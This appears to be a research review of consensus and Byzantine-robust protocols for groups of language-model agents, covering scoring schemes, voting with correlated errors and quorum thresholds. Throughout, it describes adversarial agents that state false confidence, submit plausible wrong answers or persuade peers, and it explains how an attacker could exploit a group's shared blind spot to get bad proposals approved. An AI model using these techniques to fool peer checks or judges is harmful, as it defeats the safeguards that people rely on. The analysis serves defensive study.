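The results confirm that false confidence can make CP-WBFT fail. On AIME, one liar among seven agents left every honest agent wrong on every problem. GPT-5.6-sol solved every HMMT problem alone but scored only 10% with CP-WBFT. Accuracy suffered less on MATH, perhaps because honest agents often claimed full confidence too and so tied with the liar. The researchers had no access to the internal activations of OpenAI's models, so at least the tests on those models used stated confidence rather than a hidden-state probe.

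SAC prevented the collapse in every test. It also made weak agents more accurate in most tests, by 13 percentage points on MATH-500, but not on the five commonsense sets. On MATH, weak agents gained even more under CP-WBFT, but only because the strong agents became less accurate and the two groups ended up nearly equal.

It is less clear that joining the group helped the strong agents. Their accuracy rose by three to four points on MATH-500 and the five commonsense sets but fell on the other four tests. On HMMT, GPT-5.6-sol dropped from 100% to 93%, a loss of two problems out of 30. Four of the seven agents had the right answer to every HMMT problem before they exchanged any messages, so a majority vote without discussion would have done better than six rounds of scoring and revising.

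Lee and colleagues don't report a vote on the first answers for the other tests, though it would have been a useful baseline there too. On MATH, a majority of the honest agents was right on 78% of problems after six rounds, slightly below a single GPT-4o-mini agent's score. On MATH-500, the majority reached 75%, compared with 68% for a single strong agent, but voting alone could account for some or all of that gain.

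The final scores also depend on when the protocol stops. On the 30 commonsense questions, the GPT-5 agents in the complete graph started at 83% and then scored 67%, 80%, 73%, 77%, 70% and 83% in successive rounds. Stopping one round earlier would have shown a loss of 13 points. Scores fluctuated similarly in the other two networks tested.

The experiments also did not always meet the theory's assumptions. The theory allows each agent at most three Byzantine neighbours, and the researchers counted all the strong agents as reliable. But a strong agent on MATH was wrong about one time in five. On average, more than three of the seven initial answers to a problem were wrong, so on many problems the group must have started with more unreliable agents than the theory allows. SAC's success on those problems is encouraging, but the graph-theoretic guarantee can't explain it.

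Two smaller tests on 30 MATH problems used different groups of agents. With three adversaries and no weak agents, a majority of the honest agents was right 83% to 93% of the time under SAC, depending on the network, and 50% to 60% under CP-WBFT. With nine agents, one of them adversarial, the majority was right 87% to 90% of the time under SAC and 23% to 43% under CP-WBFT. The researchers didn't test larger groups.

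The comparison also favours SAC because of the adversary it uses. In every test, the adversary replayed a weak model's answer to a different question and attached a confidence of 1. CP-WBFT relies on the reported confidence, whereas SAC does not use it. SAC's agents only had to give a low score to an answer to a different question. A fair test of SAC would attack its scoring, for example with plausible wrong answers.

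### Whose judgement other protocols trust

SAC lets every agent judge for itself. Three related protocols instead pool the judgements of several agents, and each protocol needs a rule for whose judgements count.

The earliest of them, *BlockAgents* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), is built on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can alter unnoticed. Worker agents propose answers and evaluator agents judge them. The first evaluator to publish a valid set of judgements becomes the leader, and the other evaluators debate its proposal until a majority accepts it. The blockchain records who proposed and approved what, which helps trace a bad decision afterwards but doesn't make the evaluators better at spotting one.

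**Trusted MultiLLMN.** *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses a leader, the model that received the user's question. The leader sends its answer to the other models. Each writes its own answer, compares the two, and votes against the leader if it considers its own better. The leader's answer passes if models holding more than two thirds of the voting weight support it.

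Under this rule, a weak model that makes the same mistake as the leader will approve the leader's answer, while a model that favours its own writing may reject a good one. The protocol tries to limit the harm by giving better and more trustworthy models more weight. The initial weights for quality were based on 15 volunteers' ratings of ten models. Qwen 2.5 averaged 88.7 out of 100 and SparkDesk 77.6, but the weighting formula gave Qwen 2.5 nearly eight times as much voting weight (0.206 against 0.027).

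Unequal weights also undermine the claim that the protocol tolerates any faulty minority of less than a third. By the quality weights alone, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o together hold 38% of the vote. An attacker who controlled those two of the ten models could block every decision, because the other eight couldn't reach two thirds of the vote without them.

Luo and colleagues tested security in simulations, where they drew trust weights from a probability distribution instead of measuring trustworthiness. Each simulated model approves the leader's answer with a given probability, independently of the others. They define security as the chance that approval passes two thirds, so a group that approves a wrong answer counts as a success. Security rose when the trust weights were more uneven because a few heavily weighted models can reach that threshold more easily. Volunteers rated the system's answers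 above those of single models, but the same 15 people had provided the ratings used to set the weights.

**DecentLLMs.** Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, object to having a leader propose an answer for the group to vote on. A series of bad leaders can stall the group, and the group can approve a mediocre answer when better ones exist. In their system, DecentLLMs, workers answer independently and separate evaluators score all the answers. Each evaluator gives every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual contradictions and faulty logic. The system combines the scores and selects the answer with the highest total.

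To stop dishonest evaluators from distorting the result, DecentLLMs uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three evaluators score an answer 90, 85 and 80 and two dishonest ones give it 0, the average is 51 but the median is 80.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park compared it with two voting protocols without running them. They assumed that, with nine workers, a protocol that needs two thirds of the votes would settle on the answer the evaluators ranked fourth, and one that needs a majority would settle on the answer ranked fifth. The fourth-ranked answer was right 64 times and the fifth-ranked answer 50 times. The comparison therefore shows only that answers the evaluators ranked first were right more often than those they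 ranked fourth or fifth, which is some evidence that the scores track correctness.

The evaluators were also much stronger than the workers. They included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, while the workers were open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The evaluators might have scored more than 71 by answering the questions themselves. SAC assumes a group of equals, which would have no stronger models to use as evaluators.

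Even these evaluators made serious mistakes. In one worked example with ten answers, a correct answer won with 88.2, but a wrong answer came fourth with 83.0, ahead of two correct answers that scored 80.4 and 55.6. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave that wrong answer full marks and the lowest-ranked correct answer 55. Jo and Park conclude that the scoring needs to become more reliable.

They then added dishonest evaluators to the eight honest ones in this example. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators but chose the adversary's answer with seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. The choice of median contributed to this error. Judging by the published scores, an ordinary median of each answer's total would have given the best correct answer 66 and the adversary's 39.

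Taking the median of several judges' scores can cancel out a few extreme ones, but it doesn't help when most of the judges make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model judges was never more accurate than the best single judge in the comparison, and was up to 12.8 percentage points less accurate. Picking the best judge with hindsight gave it an advantage. But when a separate grading model was confidently wrong, the median gave the same wrong verdict in 73 of 84 cases.

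### Wrong answers that look right

None of these protocols was tested against an adversary that tried to convince the scorer. SAC's adversary answered a different question from the one asked. The dishonest workers in DecentLLMs inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, and Jo and Park say these obvious signs kept the workers' scores low. A capable adversary would more likely submit a plausible error.

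*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why a good average score isn't enough in that case. A model used as a checker may catch ordinary mistakes but consistently miss errors in, for instance, long answers, and an adversary can exploit this. The paper therefore requires that a checker's chance of passing a false claim stay below a known limit, whatever strategy the adversary uses. The classical results on Byzantine agents also hold for every adversary strategy. SAC's scoring has no such limit, and its tests covered only one strategy.

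Scorers also tend to err by accepting wrong answers, which helps an adversary. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that such acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the errors by its three best small judges. Two of the three, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, are larger versions of the Qwen3 4B model that Lee and colleagues used as a strong agent in their tests.

An answer can mislead a scorer without anyone intending it to. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell if its answer is right. Three language models judged answers from seven others, with and without the explanations. Explanations from the more accurate models generally helped less, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to recognise.

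Training a model to produce responses that people prefer may add to the problem. Zhu, Truong and colleagues followed one 8-billion-parameter model through its training and looked at wrong GSM8K answers that the judges had accepted when they saw no explanation. Reading the explanation led the judges to reject 72% of such answers before preference training, but only 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing removed cues that had revealed the errors.

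Withholding explanations isn't clearly better, though. In a small test with 40 items, judges that replied immediately were right 55% of the time when they saw only the answer and 85% when they also saw the explanation. The researchers had chosen the items so that the first figure would be about 50%, which exaggerates the gain. Judges that could reason briefly before replying also reached 85% without any explanation. SAC's agents mostly exchange bare answers, which gives an adversary little chance to persuade them, but a scorer that can't solve the problem has almost no information for judging those answers.

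Telling the scorer to solve the problem first, as SAC's prompt does, helps somewhat. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this instruction on ten models that judge answers about images. It raised their rate of rejecting wrong answers that came with plausible explanations by 13%. Telling them to judge conservatively raised the rate by 25%, but the effect varied greatly between models. The rate rose by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and fell slightly for InternVL3.5 8B.

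*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of a persuasive peer in a debate without scoring. Three agents answered hard mathematics problems and read one another's responses. In some groups, one agent gave plausible reasons for a wrong answer. The table shows what happened to the honest agents when two Llama 3.1 70B agents were grouped with different third agents.

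| Third member | Changes of answer that ended wrong, first exchange | Honest agents' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 71% |
| Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 22% |

Going by the first column alone, the adversary seems to do hardly any harm compared with a third Llama. Nilayam and colleagues use such figures to calculate a break-even probability, above which a new peer is so likely to be adversarial that adding it does more harm than good. For this group, an honest peer lowers the share by 53.9 points and an adversarial one raises it by 0.9, so the break-even probability is 53.9 ÷ (53.9 + 0.9), or 98%, which would justify adding almost any unknown peer.

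But the Llama agents rarely changed their answers among themselves, so the percentage doesn't show how many more wrong changes the adversary caused. Final accuracy gives a more cautious figure. An honest peer raises it by 29 points and an adversarial one lowers it by 20, so adding a peer breaks even when the chance that it is adversarial is 29 ÷ (29 + 20), or 59%. Even that is probably too high, because the 71% includes gpt-oss-120b's own answers, and that model may be the better solver.

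Nilayam and colleagues also argue that an honest agent from a different model family can protect a group that already contains an adversary. They looked at problems that all the honest agents answered correctly at first. With two honest Llama agents and an adversarial one, at least one honest agent abandoned the correct answer on 31% of these problems. This fell to 6% when gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest Llama agents. The rate also fell with GPT-4.1 (from 9% to 5%) and on a set of science problems (from 7% to 3%). Here too, the honest agents measured include the replacement, so if gpt-oss-120b is harder to mislead than Llama, the rate would fall even if the remaining Llama agent were as easy to persuade as before.

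These debates didn't include a filter, so they don't show whether scoring would have stopped the adversary. Ju, Sun and colleagues (*Persuasion from Within*, 2026) found that a persuasive insider remained effective against existing Byzantine defences. Retraining the honest agents on examples of such attacks largely removed its influence.

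## What can a vote among fallible agents guarantee?

In a plain vote, each agent answers a question, or approves or rejects a proposal, and the group counts the votes. Unlike debates and scoring protocols, a vote doesn't require agents to judge one another's answers. The group can be far more reliable than any of its members, but only if the members tend to make different mistakes.

### Voting with independent errors

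*The Six Sigma Agent*, from the company Lyzr, is built on this hope. Its system splits a job into small steps, has several agents do each step, and takes the most common answer. It assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely. If each of five agents is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

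or about 0.12%. With 13 agents, a wrong majority would occur about once in a million steps. The system's target, borrowed from manufacturing, is 3.4 errors per million.

The paper also assumes that when agents are wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer. It uses this assumption to justify treating errors as crashes, because wrong votes spread across different answers do little more harm than missing votes.

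It reports 3.4 errors per million with a mix of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, but this is hard to reconcile with the design. The system starts with five agents and calls up to eight more only if the vote is contested. In the published algorithm, an answer wins once 60% of the agents give it, so a wrong answer can win with three votes out of five. Even if errors were independent, three or more of the five agents would be wrong about 1,160 times per million. The reported rate is possible only if agents that are wrong almost never give the same wrong answer.

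### What a shared blind spot does

Suppose seven agents vote on proposed changes to a company's servers, and a change needs five approvals. Each agent wrongly approves 20% of bad proposals. If their errors are independent, the chance that a bad proposal passes is

21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.0047

or about 0.5%, which is more than 40 times better than a single agent.

Suppose the agents share a blind spot, such as the same misreading of a security rule, and all seven approve the 10% of bad proposals that fall into it. Each agent errs independently on one in nine of the remaining bad proposals. Each agent's overall error rate is still 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9), so measuring the agents' error rates individually would not reveal the blind spot. But the group now approves about 10% of bad proposals.

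| Approvals needed | Bad proposals passed, independent errors | Bad proposals passed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.47% | 10.03% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 10.00% |
| 15 of 21 | 0.00005% | 10.00% |

If all the agents share a blind spot that lets 10% of bad proposals through, neither a stricter threshold nor more agents with the same blind spot can lower that rate. A stricter threshold also blocks more good proposals. If each of seven agents independently rejects 10% of good proposals by mistake, a unanimity rule lets only 48% of them through.

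*The Six Sigma Agent* does consider correlated errors. It gives this upper limit on the group's error rate:

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × p

Here p is each agent's error rate and ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, from 0 for none to 1 if they always err together. The paper puts ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families and concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. But with ρ at 0.08 and p at 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. With 13 agents, the limit would fall to 3.4 per million only if ρ were below about 0.00005.

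The formula also treats agents as either erring together or erring independently. He and Yu point out that the correlation between pairs of agents doesn't determine how often a whole quorum errs. Two hypothetical groups of seven agents illustrate this. In both, every agent is equally likely to be among those that err.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No agent approves | 65% of bad proposals | 20% of bad proposals |
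| Exactly one approves | never | 70% |
| Exactly four approve | 35% | never |
| All seven approve | never | 10% |
| Each agent's error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Any two given agents err together | 10% | 10% |
| Bad proposals passed with a threshold of four | 35% | 10% |
| Bad proposals passed with a threshold of five | 0% | 10% |

The groups have the same individual error rates and the same correlation between pairs (0.375), but only one is perfectly safe with a threshold of five. With a threshold of four, the formula above gives a limit of 9.6% for both groups, but group A passes 35% of bad proposals. To know what a vote guarantees, a designer has to measure how often many agents approve the same bad proposal.

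### The Honest Quorum Problem

He and Yu use the name "Honest Quorum Problem" for cases in which a quorum of agents follows the protocol and still approves an invalid proposal. "Honest" describes only the agents' conduct in the protocol, where they sign their votes, reply on time and never vote both ways. In He and Yu's example, several agents review a request to let an account with read-only access to a live system change it. A quorum approves the request, although the change crosses a boundary meant to isolate the part of the system that controls the rest.

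They prove that no rule that only counts votes can exclude this:

1. Any useful rule must accept some record of signed votes, or it would never approve anything.
2. Take one such record and imagine two situations that could have produced it. In the first, the proposal is valid. In the second, it is invalid, and every agent that approved it missed the problem.
3. The rule has only the record to go on, and the record is the same in both situations, so the rule accepts the invalid proposal too.

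A stricter threshold changes which records the rule accepts, but the argument still holds. He and Yu conclude that a guarantee also requires an automatic test of validity, a trusted checker, independent evidence, or a limit on how many agents will wrongly approve the same proposal. The first three rely on a source of truth outside the vote. He and Yu develop the fourth, which still relies on the vote but requires knowing how the agents fail.

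They set two separate budgets for agents that follow the protocol:

- **Wrong approvals (e).** The number of agents that wrongly approve a bad proposal exceeds e only with a small probability, δ.
- **Unusable votes (u).** The number of agents that fail to give a good proposal a usable approval exceeds u only with a small probability, ε. An agent may have rejected it by mistake, abstained, replied too late or answered in a form that the system can't match with the others.

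In the server example with δ set to 5%, if errors are independent, four or more agents wrongly approve 3.3% of bad proposals and three or more approve 14.8%, so e is 3. With the shared blind spot, all seven agents approve 10% of bad proposals, so e is 7.

### Choosing a threshold for seven agents

Suppose a group has N agents, up to f of which are Byzantine in the full sense that they may do anything. A proposal passes with q approvals. He and Yu derive three conditions:

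1. **q > f + e.** A bad proposal can't pass, even if every Byzantine agent joins those that approve it by mistake.
2. **2q − N > f.** Two conflicting proposals can't both pass, because any two quorums share at least one agent that votes only once.
3. **q ≤ N − f − u.** A good proposal can pass even if every Byzantine agent withholds its vote.

The table applies them to seven agents.

| Byzantine agents (f) | Wrong approvals (e) | Unusable votes (u) | Lowest safe q | Highest q that avoids stalling | Result |
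|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | q = 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | q = 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | No threshold works |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | q = 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | No threshold works |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | q = 4 |
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 7 | No threshold works |

The first row has seven agents, the classical minimum for tolerating two Byzantine ones. With a threshold of five approvals, a bad proposal still fails if both Byzantine agents and two of the others approve it. But if both Byzantine agents stay silent and one of the other five wrongly rejects a good proposal, only four approvals remain and the group stalls. Any group of language models that just meets the classical bound can therefore be stalled by one mistaken rejection when its Byzantine agents withhold their votes.

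The last row is the server example with the shared blind spot. Keeping wrong decisions below 5% there would require eight approvals, but there are only seven agents, so no threshold works. If the agents' errors were independent, four approvals would be enough.

Mistaken agents don't appear in the second condition because an agent that votes only once can't help pass two conflicting proposals, however bad its judgement. When f is 1 and e is 2, seven agents can be enough, as the fourth row of the table shows. Counting each mistaken approver as Byzantine would require 3(f + e) + 1 agents, which is ten in this case.

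The two rows with one Byzantine agent are He and Yu's own illustration. The row with no workable threshold represents seven copies of one model, and the other represents a mixture of three model families. He and Yu invented the budgets, so the comparison shows how much diversity would help if it reduced shared errors by that amount, but not whether it does reduce them.

The guarantee is only as good as the estimates of e and u. To estimate them, a designer runs the group on proposals already known to be good or bad, counts the errors on each, and sets the budgets near the top of the range, with a margin for sampling error. Rare failures are hard to rule out this way. If a group passes none of 300 bad test proposals, the designer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. He and Yu recommend that the estimates expire, typically after 30 days, and that the group be retested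 after any change to a model, its tools or its sources.

An attacker may also choose which proposals the group sees. The blind spot in the server example covers 10% of bad proposals, so it lets through 10% of them if they arrive at random. An attacker who finds the blind spot can submit only proposals that fall into it, and all of them will pass.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program so that a vote among the versions can override any one team's bug. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment, which He and Yu cite as a precedent, and showed that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

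Language models have even more in common, since they often learn from overlapping data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

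Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on errors. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added about seven percentage points to the agreement rate, and a shared design added about eight. Using different companies' models is only a partial remedy, because more accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, if two models from different companies are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both are wrong on the first leaderboard.

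Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure compares their agreement with what independent models would show:

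similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time, and both would pick the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, their similarity is (76 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3) = 0.31. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final choices.

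Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Harder questions made models only slightly more similar, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Similarity also affected how models judged each other. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even when accuracy was controlled for. In a vote on a peer's proposal, the agents most like the proposer may therefore be the most likely to approve its mistakes.

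These figures describe pairs, so they don't show how often a whole group fails. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer, examining 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions, or about 1.3%. If each model were wrong half the time and errors were independent, all 37 would be wrong on less than one question in a hundred billion, on average.

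No vote could have produced the right answer on those 160 questions, though it might have shown that the models disagreed. If the models had chosen at random among the wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. The actual share was spread fairly evenly from that level up to 100%, so on some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer. These models are now old, and some of the 160 answers in the key may be wrong.

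### Polling models for the truth

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting helps when answers can't be checked. They asked five open models, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters, a set of yes-or-no questions, putting each question to each model 25 times. On 100 factual questions, taking the majority of a model's 25 answers raised accuracy over a typical single answer by 5.9 percentage points for one model and 2.2 points for another, and made almost no difference for the other three. On 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the change ranged from a loss of about three points to a gain of less than two. Pooling the five models' 125 answers to each question didn't consistently improve accuracy either.

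The exam questions are close to a worst case for voting. Individual models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the exam's creators had discarded questions that leading models could answer. Voting makes a group worse when most of its members are wrong. With so few questions, changes of a few points could also be due to chance. But yes-or-no questions have a general weakness, because any two agents that are wrong give the same wrong answer.

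The results on mathematics are therefore more informative, because a math problem has many possible wrong answers. When several models failed the same problem in the MATH dataset, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Raising a single model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it samples, from 0.7 to 1.0 changed its most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

Some correlation doesn't come from shared knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, with no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed more than their general preferences for particular letters would explain, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Perhaps they responded to the same features of each string.

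They also tried the "surprisingly popular" rule, which is designed for cases in which the majority is wrong. Each voter also predicts how others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets a larger share of the vote than predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Philadelphia gets only 80%, so the rule rejects it.

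The rule needs an informed minority that can foresee the majority's mistake, and the models rarely provided one. On the exam questions, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on those questions, which could be true only if the majority did even worse. The models were better at predicting other models' answers than at judging whether those answers were true.

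*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a better result for voting across models. It took 12 candidate answers to each question from one strong model, Qwen3-235B, and used agreement among different models to choose between them. On seven benchmarks, this method was 0.5 to 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing Qwen3-235B's most common answer. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, the method matched a perfect selector given the same candidates. The paper attributes the gains to models making different errors, but it also measures a minimum error rate set by the errors they share.

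The two studies are compatible. Different models can correct one another when the right answer gets votes from all of them and their wrong answers scatter, as often happens in mathematics. That is a reason to mix models, but the gain depends on the task, so using models from different companies doesn't by itself guarantee an improvement.

### Groups that never decide

A group can also fail without approving anything wrong. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, only 41.6% of the groups made up entirely of honest agents reached valid agreement on a number. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a public reason, read the others' proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended once two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

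If every agent had followed a simple rule and switched to the lowest number proposed in the first round, they would all have agreed in the second. The language models instead had to predict which number the others would choose, and they often failed. Groups based on Qwen3 14B reached valid agreement in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3 8B. Adding agents makes a vote more accurate when errors are independent, but here it made agreement less likely, with success falling from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

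Qwen3 14B groups reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned that some agents might be Byzantine, compared with 75.4% when it didn't. Groups without the warning also settled in about half the time. Every agent was in fact honest, so the warning could not have helped.

This comparison may overstate the effect of merely mentioning Byzantine agents, because the other prompt described a "Cooperative Consensus Game" and assured the agents that all of them were honest. The warning prompt also contradicted itself, telling agents in one place that *all* agents must propose the same number to win, and in another that only the honest ones must. An agent that followed the first instruction would wait for the Byzantine agents to agree. Part of the 16-point gap may therefore come from the reassurance or from confusion rather than from suspicion.

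In He and Yu's terms, a suspicious agent that withholds its vote adds to the unusable votes, and groups with real adversaries can tolerate few of those. Berdoz and colleagues also ran groups of eight honest agents with one to four Byzantine ones. The table applies the third condition to their stopping rule, assuming the Byzantine agents never vote to stop.

| Byzantine agents | Group size | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes the group can spare |
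|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

In the experiment, even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the rate of valid agreement. Groups rarely settled on an invalid result, so Byzantine agents lowered the rate mainly by preventing decisions. With three or four of them, one hesitant honest agent is enough to keep the game going until time runs out. The Byzantine agents had limited powers, since each had to send the same message to everyone.

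A failure to decide is often safer than a wrong decision, and a system can refer the undecided question to a person. A warning could also be worthwhile if it helped agents resist real adversaries, but the comparison between prompts didn't test this. Still, a group that fails to decide in a quarter of runs, even when its members know that everyone is honest, needs a fallback.

### When do two answers count as the same?

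Votes on a number or a yes-or-no question are easy to count, but votes on free text require a rule for when two answers match. A rule that is too strict splits the votes of agents that agree and stalls the group, while one that is too loose counts answers that differ as agreement.

He and Yu give an example of each problem. In the first, two agents propose the same access permission for a storage folder but list its parts in a different order. A system that compares the text character by character counts these as different proposals, so neither may reach a quorum. Sorting the parts into a standard order before the comparison solves this. In the opposite case, two agents approve identical text containing a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any file name, but one takes it to cover only files directly in the folder and the other takes it to include every subfolder. The system counts two approvals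 for one proposal, although the agents disagree about what it allows.

*The Six Sigma Agent* compares answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. It groups answers whose similarity is at least 0.85, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" can count as the same vote. The largest group wins, and a language model picks the best answer within it, which again relies on a model's judgement. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to agreement, because two answers can disagree even when their text differs only by a digit or a "not".

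*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* tested whether embeddings can be used to detect when agents agree on their reasons as well as their verdict. Its protocol certifies both the verdict and the reasoning if at least 2f + 1 agents give the same verdict and their texts are close enough together. If enough verdicts match but the texts are too far apart, it certifies only the verdict. Otherwise, it returns no decision.

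The researchers measured distance as the angle between embeddings and set the limit at about 37 degrees. They then simulated adversaries that gave the same verdict as most honest agents but supported it with corrupted reasoning. Honest texts were typically about 30 degrees from the centre of their group, and one in ten was more than 57 degrees away. Corrupted texts were typically 33 to 49 degrees away, depending on the attack. The distances for honest and corrupted texts therefore overlapped so much that no limit could separate the two well.

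With the false alarm rate set at 5% of honest texts, a comparison of wording caught 38% to 80% of the attacks, while the embeddings caught at most 8%. The format of the answers mattered even more. Requiring agents to answer in a more tightly specified form brought honest texts about 20 times closer together, while the attacks stayed as far away as before.

Checking the agents' reasoning produced a fuller record of what they agreed on, which an auditor can use later, but it didn't make the group's decisions safer or more frequent. The paper proves that, for the same guarantee about the verdict, the check on reasoning can never allow a decision that a plain vote would refuse. In the tests, both approaches certified the same tasks.

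A stricter answer format can also make honest mistakes more harmful. In free text, two wrong agents will often write different things, so neither answer gains much support. If they can only choose between "yes" and "no", they give the same wrong answer even when their mistakes are unrelated. A strict format thus reduces the number of unusable votes but can increase the number of wrong approvals that count together, so a designer needs to measure both with the format the group will use.

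## How does mutual checking fare in larger groups and realistic work?

Errors are harder to count in jobs such as auditing software or reviewing a scientific paper than in quiz questions, because these jobs often have no answer key. They also take hours rather than seconds, and one agent's mistake can become the starting point for another's task. There are few studies of such work, and most measure what the group produced rather than how often its members caught each other's errors.

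### Peer review in a search for security flaws

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent received the same prompt, its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent then decided whether each submitted flaw was new and real. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

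Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about three per million. But the group could search anywhere, and roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search. Inside those directories, the group found about five flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The group found only 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws and missed the other nine.

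These totals don't show what the peer review contributed. Anthropic doesn't report how many false findings the reviewing agents stopped, how many they passed on to the arbiter, or how many real flaws they rejected. The arbiter could have done most of the useful checking. The task also tolerates missed flaws, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the other agents' work.

In another experiment, the agents had to build on each other's code. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and substantial shared work.

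All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves. Adding an instruction to the prompt to form specialised teams, including play testers, made little difference. Anthropic attributes the result to the models' poor taste in games. If that is right, an agent testing a game would have had the same poor taste as the agents that built it, and would have found little to object to.

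### Trusting a liar, ignoring a witness

Anthropic also tested whether agents notice an unreliable peer. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. The prompt included no warning that a source might be unreliable, but the lies would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

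As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to what an agent could achieve if it knew who was lying. For this kind of detection, the listener only has to compare reports and remember who contradicted whom, without knowing anything about the routes.

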